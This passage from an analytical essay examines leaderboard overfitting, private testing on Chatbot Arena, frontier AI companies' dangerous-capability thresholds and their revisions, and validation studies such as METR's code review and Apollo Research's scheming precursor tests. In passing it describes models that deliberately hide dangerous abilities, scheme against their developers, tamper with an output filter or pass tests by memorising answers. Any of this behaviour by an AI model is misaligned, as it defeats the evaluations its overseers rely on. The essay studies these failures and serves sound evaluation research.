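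They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting (tuning to the particular test questions), so this is better evidence that the Ladder is harmless than that contests need it. An entrant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

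### A new test for old image models

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test photographs for almost a decade without any such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 benchmarks to find out how much this had inflated the scores. They drew new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The table gives four of the ImageNet models, from weakest to strongest.

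| Model | Original test | New test | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The pattern across models does not fit overfitting as an explanation for these large falls. Researchers had far more opportunity to tune later models to the old photographs. If this tuning had produced their higher scores, the later models should have lost much of their advantage on new photographs. Instead, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, each point gained on the original test went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the rankings hardly changed.

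Chance can't explain the falls either, because with 10,000 new photographs it would move accuracy only about a point up or down. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had asked online workers to pick out the images that matched each label, and the models classified the most frequently picked images more accurately. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when a new test used only those images, but 11.8 points lower on the main new test, whose images were picked about as often as the original ones. All the images in both new tests were correctly labelled, so a seemingly minor choice about which to include changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

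The evidence against heavy overfitting is strong, but some overfitting is still possible, because the rankings would have held up just as well if tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount. Blum and Hardt had already suggested that reusing a test might do little harm if researchers use it only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, because they are then in effect following the Ladder.

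### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The Ladder limits what an entrant learns from failed attempts, but a company that tests many versions privately can see every score and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

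To measure how much luck could change a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

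In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators estimated the gain from luck at only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes come in. They also pointed out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they objected that the simulation confused finding a version that is really better, which is part of a benchmark's purpose, with picking one that was lucky.

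That objection is right, and it makes the 100-point figure a poor estimate of luck. But the size of the effect depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. The margins around the two identical copies were about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, and with that error the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. The overlap in the margins doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from the gap even when it is entirely due to chance.

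A version can also win because it suits the site's voters. The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version. In their first response to Singh and colleagues, the operators stressed that they publish scores only for models that companies release. Willison, a software developer, objected that this left out the main problem, that a company can look at all the scores before deciding what to release.

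The site, now called Arena, still allows companies to test several versions privately. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score from private testing counts as preliminary until the released model has received enough new votes. This should reduce the bias but won't remove it if Arena pools the old votes with the new ones. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. A score based only on the new votes would avoid this bias.

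### How large is the effect on current leaderboards?

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 benchmarks for language models. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's questions, ranked the models on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for sample size, they estimated that luck inflated the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest estimate was for a test with only 50 questions.

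On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two systems shared first place in February 2026 with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues adjusted this down to 78.3%. Treating all 173 entries as equally good and independent would have suggested inflation of about 5 points, but most entries were clearly weaker than the leaders, and many failed the same tasks. Still, the record rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment. The year's progress was real, but several individual records could easily have been luck.

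As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's questions and scored the winner on the other half. Their correction reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.4 points to 0.7. But it covers only luck in the choice of questions, so it can't account for versions that a company tested and never published.

Yang and Chen ask how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. They looked at 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on six benchmarks. Even assuming every developer tried just one version, only three gaps were larger than chance would explain. One of those three would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more versions.

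### What a retest can reveal

A model with a high score may do worse on a retest because it was lucky the first time, because its developer trained it on leaked test questions, or because the new test is harder or measures something else. For example, an old coding test might measure only whether code passes automated checks, while the new one measures whether a project would accept it. These explanations predict different results, especially for models that did badly the first time.

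| Explanation | High scorers repeat the old questions | High scorers take a new test | Low scorers take a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in writing the answers | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Luck in which questions came up | Little change | Fall | Rise |
| Training on leaked questions | Little change | Fall | Little change, if they had not seen the questions |
| A harder or different new test | Little change | Fall | Usually fall too |

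Nitarach's variant fits the first row, since its score fell on the same problems. The ImageNet models fit the last row, because the scores of weak and strong models fell by similar amounts. The size of the fall also helps to separate luck from leaked questions. In the example with 20 equally good versions, luck should account for a fall of about 6 points in the winner's score on a 200-question test and about 3 on an 800-question test. If the whole test has leaked, the fall can be much larger, and a longer test won't reduce it.

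Training on questions similar to a benchmark's is harder to classify than training on leaked ones. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the same style. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to votes by visitors. Even if the gain did carry over, the model could do well on new Arena questions and lose its advantage only on a different kind of task.

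Recht and colleagues could argue against heavy overfitting because they retested dozens of models, including weak ones. A developer who gives a new test only to the winning model would expect a lower score under any of the four explanations.

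## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies since 2023

Developers competing on a leaderboard want their models to reach the cut, but when they test for dangerous abilities they usually hope the model stays below it, because reaching it may require expensive safeguards or a delayed release. They also write the threshold, pick the tests and judge the result, and they can revise all of these as their models improve.

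### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The central idea is what Anthropic calls an if-then commitment. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add stricter safeguards, which might include programs that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic hoped that the rule would push its staff to build safeguards early, and that each finding that a model had such an ability would help persuade governments and other companies to act.

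Such a commitment works only if the company can infer a model's capabilities from its test scores, and then infer from those capabilities how much harm people could cause with the model.

Scores can understate a model's ability when tests don't bring it out fully. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network in which models did up to 59% better when testers let them process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off. A model that always fails under a low limit might therefore succeed under a higher one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray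 and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model might also deliberately conceal a dangerous ability. Scores can overstate ability as well, since a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm an ability could cause by multiplying three quantities: the number of attempted attacks, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. An attack with several necessary stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of planning an attack properly, 10% of getting the materials, 5% of making the weapon and 20% of delivering it. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. If an AI model makes good planning certain, the chance rises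 fivefold to 1 in 1,000, but the attack will still almost always fail at a later stage. If the model also raises the chance of making the weapon to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 100.

The harm also depends on who can use the model. A model that anyone can download could do far more damage than the same model restricted to its developer's staff.

Even when both inferences are right, the safeguards may not work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

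### How three companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that Anterola and colleagues quote. OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
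| Weapons, helping people with basic training or modest resources | Significantly helps them make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: meaningfully helps them create known biological or chemical threats | Helps them enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Weapons, helping experts | Replaces one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without human help | No threshold |
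| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on fairly well defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this unaided against many well defended critical systems | Helps with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so its staff need only infer ability from test results. Google DeepMind's thresholds describe the harm that would follow, so its staff must also infer harm from that ability before they can say a model has crossed one. The same model could reach OpenAI's High level and remain below Google DeepMind's threshold.

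The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the steps it will take on its own from more demanding steps that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

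A threshold based on how much a model helps also needs a starting point for comparison. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A fixed starting point prevents dangerous abilities from building up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the one before, no single step would look large, but the attacker would be about six times as likely to succeed with the last model as at the start.

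None of the three companies states how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", or how much harm is "severe". Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards without deciding whether a model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology later that year, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in that category. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's weapons threshold.

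### Thresholds with a number

Some developers have set numerical thresholds instead of using such vague words. Magic, which develops AI for programming, set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, set a numerical limit on dishonesty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out these two companies for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

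Outsiders can check a numerical threshold more easily than a judgement about "significant help", but a precise score can still be a poor measure of danger. Magic's policy covers biological weapons, and a coding score is little evidence of whether a model could help make one. The score makes more sense as a trigger for closer testing. Magic promised to develop detailed tests of dangerous abilities before deploying its most advanced coding models.

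xAI's limit is a safety threshold, so the winner's curse could make a model look more honest than it is if the company tested many versions and released the one with the best result. xAI also left itself room to depart from its numbers, describing them as thresholds that it "may utilize".

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming tests in advance in its safety policy. It had decided that such tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Since then, its staff have had to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. This avoids tying the policy to an outdated test, but it makes the result harder for anyone else to check.

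### The comparison of April 2026

In April 2026 two companies announced models with similar skill at cyberattacks, but only one of the companies had a threshold that applied. Anterola and colleagues compare the models on a simulated attack with 32 steps, which no model released before 2026 had completed. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, both completed 22 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

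OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a programme to give trusted users access, and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. They describe Mythos Preview as substantially more capable than GPT-5.5 on this test, where it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance (p = .17), and an earlier report had put Mythos Preview at 3 of 10.

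Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold to be decided later. Williams and Freund note that the company then dropped the subject from the policy without explaining why. Anthropic still responded to the danger by offering Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for participating organisations, but outsiders had no earlier promise against which to judge this response. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds for all companies, partly because of such gaps.

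### How Anthropic revised its thresholds

Anthropic's original 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint" that would only lead to more testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now thought the ability did not need stricter safeguards at the level first chosen. It also dropped a rule that testing should leave a sixfold margin of computing power below each threshold, because it could not predict the right margin with confidence.

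On 31 March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, removing that threshold and keeping a single one for AI research, based on the old upper threshold. It also dropped its promise that, once a model could replace a junior researcher, it would make the case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

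The rewrite also removed the previous version's broader public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Another reason for the rewrite was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has passed. Its example was biology, where a model can pass the quick tests and still leave people uncertain how dangerous it is. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to get more evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that each crossing would help persuade others to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

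On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that its AI research threshold referred to a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The February wording, about compressing two years of AI progress into one, could also have meant that researchers had become twice as productive. In the policy's example of a normal year, more computing power and better methods have the same combined effect as multiplying computing power by 9. At double speed, one year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, since they may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

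The difference between the two readings later turned out to be very large. In November, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures are from an investigation by METR, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

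On 26 May Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons. A model met the old threshold if it could significantly help teams with expert support make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April, the company had written in a safety report on Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already met this threshold on a literal reading. It considered that reading a poor guide to the danger it had in mind and said it would probably change the wording. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace a leading specialist, which seems to require much more ability. The damage required is slightly lower, since weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 now count.

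The AI research threshold changed again on 8 July. Under the new version, AI help that doubles the pace of progress does not cross the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, so that the help only maintains the old pace. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue at the same pace, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

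### A threshold met by expectation

Four months later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing documents that it had met the revised threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A report dated the day before had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met when it expects the rate of progress to double.

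Waiting for proof would have made the decision late, since test scores reflect research that is already finished. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how fast it expected them to improve.

The measurements were also very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

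METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for progress since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as roughly a bell curve gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. The policy doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from extra staff or computing power, but METR thought that AI had caused most of the speed-up. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

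Few outsiders can settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the removal, saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

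### Does a threshold that moves still bind?

Critics object that a company can't be bound by a rule it rewrites whenever its models get close to the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with saying openly that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future agreements harder. In a companion post, the blogger adds that everything depends on trusting Anthropic because it can change the new policy at any time. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards unless it publishes its changes and the reasons for them.

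Defenders answer that the early thresholds were guesses, because nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would matter or how to test for them. Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy. It applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model needed them, and the rewritten policy did not remove them. Williams and Freund were at first unhappy about losing the promise to pause, but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They point out that earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones.

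In the tumour-marker studies, researchers knew which patients had died when they chose the cuts. Anthropic could not have fitted its revised thresholds to outcomes in this way, because nobody knows yet how much harm these AI models will do. But it did know its models' test results and the consequences of crossing a threshold, much like an examiner who moves the pass mark after reading the papers. A revised threshold most resembles a post-hoc cut when a company knows that a model is near the threshold, moves the threshold away from it, and has no good reason for the change apart from the model's results.

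| Revision | What Anthropic knew at the time | Direction | Resemblance to a post-hoc cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, self-copying becomes a checkpoint | Results from a year of testing | Looser | Some |
| March 2025, new weapons threshold and split research threshold | Its models might eventually need safeguards beyond the next level | More detailed | Little |
| February 2026, junior researcher threshold removed | It could barely rule out a crossing | Looser | Strong |
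| April 2026, "doubling" defined as speed of progress | Readers had found two meanings | Harder to reach than on the other reading | Slight |
| May 2026, new weapons threshold reworded | Many models met the literal wording | Mostly looser | Strong in timing, weaker in substance |
| July 2026, steady progress excluded | Staff had raised cases that the wording did not settle | Looser | Some |

The February change is the hardest to defend. Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly tell whether its latest model had reached it. Its published reasons were that thresholds had proved ambiguous and that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Neither reason shows that a model able to replace a junior researcher would be less dangerous than the company had thought. Anthropic began publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which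 partly replaced the lost requirement. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The May revision has a better justification, even though Anthropic knew that its models met the old wording. A phrase such as "significantly help" could apply to many useful tools, and Anthropic announced the problem before changing the wording. Many models already met the literal wording, which suggests that it was too broad from the start. The new wording is still favourable to Anthropic, and it would be more convincing if outside experts had chosen it without knowing how the models had scored.

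The April change mostly clarified an ambiguous sentence, and Anthropic chose the more natural reading of "two years of progress in one". The July revision also had a reason that did not depend on any model's score, but its timing was awkward because it took effect a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold.

The November declaration is evidence against the critics' view. Anthropic declared a crossing early, based on forecasts, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If it had been determined never to cross its own threshold, it could have pointed to an estimate just below 2 and waited.

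But crossing the threshold had also come to require less of Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, one reason for the February rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing, because it might then have had to pause. Under the current policy, a crossing leads mainly to security research, closer monitoring of the company's AI development, checks on its models' behaviour and published reports, some of which need outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when they have all made a strong case that their own models are safe. So the change may have made Anthropic more honest about crossings while making each crossing matter less.

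On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced stronger steps, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The policy's list of steps for this threshold includes neither measure.

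## Checks of AI pass marks against later outcomes

AI companies have revised their thresholds with very little evidence about what models do after passing or failing a test. A few researchers have compared test results with something closer to a real outcome, in programming, in tests for scheming and in a biology laboratory, but none could use actual harm as the outcome.

### Would the project accept the code?

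In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, a model has to change the code of an open-source project to fix a reported problem. An automated grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. In practice, the maintainers who decide which changes to merge into a project may reject code that passes every test.

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often project maintainers would reject AI-written changes that pass automated tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest from late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. After METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would still have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

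The adjustment relies on 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these in a new review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the grader's, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of the changes that passed, or 56% after the adjustment. The adjusted figure is fairly uncertain. It is 38% divided by 0.68, the estimated acceptance rate for good code, and that estimate comes from only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted figure between 48% and 70%. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers never accept bad code. If s is the share of passing changes that deserve merging,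 and reviewers accept 68% of those and a share f of the rest, then 0.38 = 0.68s + f(1 − s). This makes s 56% if f is zero, but only 48% if f is 10%.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Some rejected changes only ignored a project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers worked on old versions of the software without their usual automated checks and may have recognised the human changes. The gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another. A single maintainer did all the reviewing in the latter, so the larger gap may partly reflect how strict that person was.

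The grader's scores also rose faster than the maintainers', by about 10 points a year, but METR considers the evidence for this difference weak. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, doubts that such gaps will last. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that AI abilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly.

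### Correct code that fails the tests

METR's main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every change that had failed the automated tests. But the maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, which seem to be part of the 296, since the passing changes total 265. The 31 covered 27 tasks, and the grader had rejected a valid change in only one of those tasks. Applying that rate of one in 27 to all the failing changes gives a rough estimate of the four groups, without the adjustment for inconsistent reviewing.

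| | Would be merged | Would be rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | about 100 | about 165 |
| Failed the automated tests | about 7 | about 193 |

On these numbers the tests are informative. A change that passed was about ten times as likely to be acceptable as one that failed. The tests passed 93% of the acceptable changes (their sensitivity) but failed only 54% of the unacceptable ones (their specificity). However, the bottom row is based on very little data. METR had not chosen the 31 changes at random, and even if it had, one task in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to 19%. At 19%, the sensitivity would be about 72%, and the gap between the maintainers and the grader would shrink from 35 points to 27.

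METR defended its assumption partly by pointing out that engineers had screened the benchmark for unfair tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had shown that the screening missed many of them. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82. In 49, the tests required details that the task left open. One test required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

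A correct solution that fails one of these tasks is a success among the non-qualifiers. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so there could be many more such successes than METR's small sample suggests. But OpenAI counted flawed tasks rather than correct solutions that failed, and a model's answer to a flawed task may still be wrong, or correct but too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

METR looked mostly at changes that passed, and OpenAI at tasks that a model often failed. Their results show that the tests pass some unsuccessful work and fail some successful work, but not what share of the failed work was successful, which we would need to calculate the sensitivity. METR and OpenAI also defined success differently. The benchmark scores were clearly too high as a forecast of how much code a project would merge without further work, but they may have been too low as a measure of how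 many problems the models could solve.

The two errors affect some models more than others, so they don't simply cancel out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not include, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced that option. A model that has memorized the answer can therefore pass a badly written test that rejects another model's correct solution.

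OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, but others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. Engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9% of all tasks, and a separate AI-assisted review gave it for 4%. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

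The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the engineers closely reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. A scan looks too accurate for the same reason when doctors mostly order biopsies after abnormal results. If 5% of the 445 unflagged tasks are also broken, the total share rises by another 3 points.

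### An early-warning test that gave little warning

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, avoided this problem by giving every model both an early-warning test and the later test that the first was supposed to predict. Like the Air Forces experiment, it kept the low scorers, so all four groups were visible.

In May 2024 Apollo wrote "precursor" tests for abilities a model would need to scheme. Some required a model to reason about itself. In one, a filter replaced certain words in the model's output, and the model had to notice this and change the filter before it could write a particular email. Others required it to keep track of what someone else knew, for example by planning a party without revealing a baby's sex to a parent who wanted a surprise. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, which give a model a goal that conflicts with its developers' or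 users' aims and record whether it deceives or undermines them. Both sets had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

Apollo Research ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models for *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). The standard error of a model's score on one test is therefore at most 5 percentage points, so luck in individual runs can't explain much of the result.

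For each level of difficulty, the researchers paired each of ten thresholds on the precursor tests with each of ten on the scheming tests, making 100 pairs. They were most concerned about misses, which are models that scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some pairs had few or no misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, one of Apollo's pairs combines a precursor threshold of 0.32 with a scheming threshold of 0.85, and there can be few misses if hardly any model scores above 0.85 for scheming.

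Suppose only one of the 22 models exceeds the scheming threshold and 11 reach the precursor threshold. Even if the two tests are unrelated, there is a 50% chance that the one model is among the 11 and the early warning looks perfect. If two models exceed the scheming threshold, the chance that both are among the 11 is still 24% (11/22 × 10/21). A very low precursor threshold also avoids misses, because nearly every model triggers the warning, but it produces many false alarms.

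Apollo looked for pairs whose precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. If models acquire the simpler abilities first, a model that scores 0.5 on scheming should already have scored at least 0.5 on the precursors. Many of these pairs had misses. Apollo judged the miss and false-alarm rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

Trying 100 pairs and looking for good ones makes a test seem more useful than it is, just as trying every cut did for tumour markers. An evaluator in May 2024 would have had to choose a precursor threshold before the scheming tests existed. Apollo makes a similar point about predicting scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line. The easy precursor tests predicted the easy scheming tests better than the medium or hard ones predicted theirs, but nobody could have known in advance which to trust. The precursor tests did badly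 even with the advantage of this search, which makes the negative result more convincing.

The hard versions failed partly because many depended on a single unusual insight. Few models checked whether something was altering their output, so even very capable ones scored zero. The scheming tests also measure both whether a model can scheme and whether it is inclined to. General capability correlated .82 with precursor scores but only .41 with scheming scores. A capable model with no inclination to scheme would count as a false alarm, even if the precursor test had measured its ability correctly.

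Apollo calls this work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and thinks both sets of tests could be much better. Other precursor tests might be more predictive. The outcome was also just another test result, so even a perfect match would not have shown that either set of tests predicts scheming in real use. Apollo recommends measuring the dangerous ability directly where possible, and hopes other evaluators will check their own tests in the same way.

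### From biology questions to laboratory work

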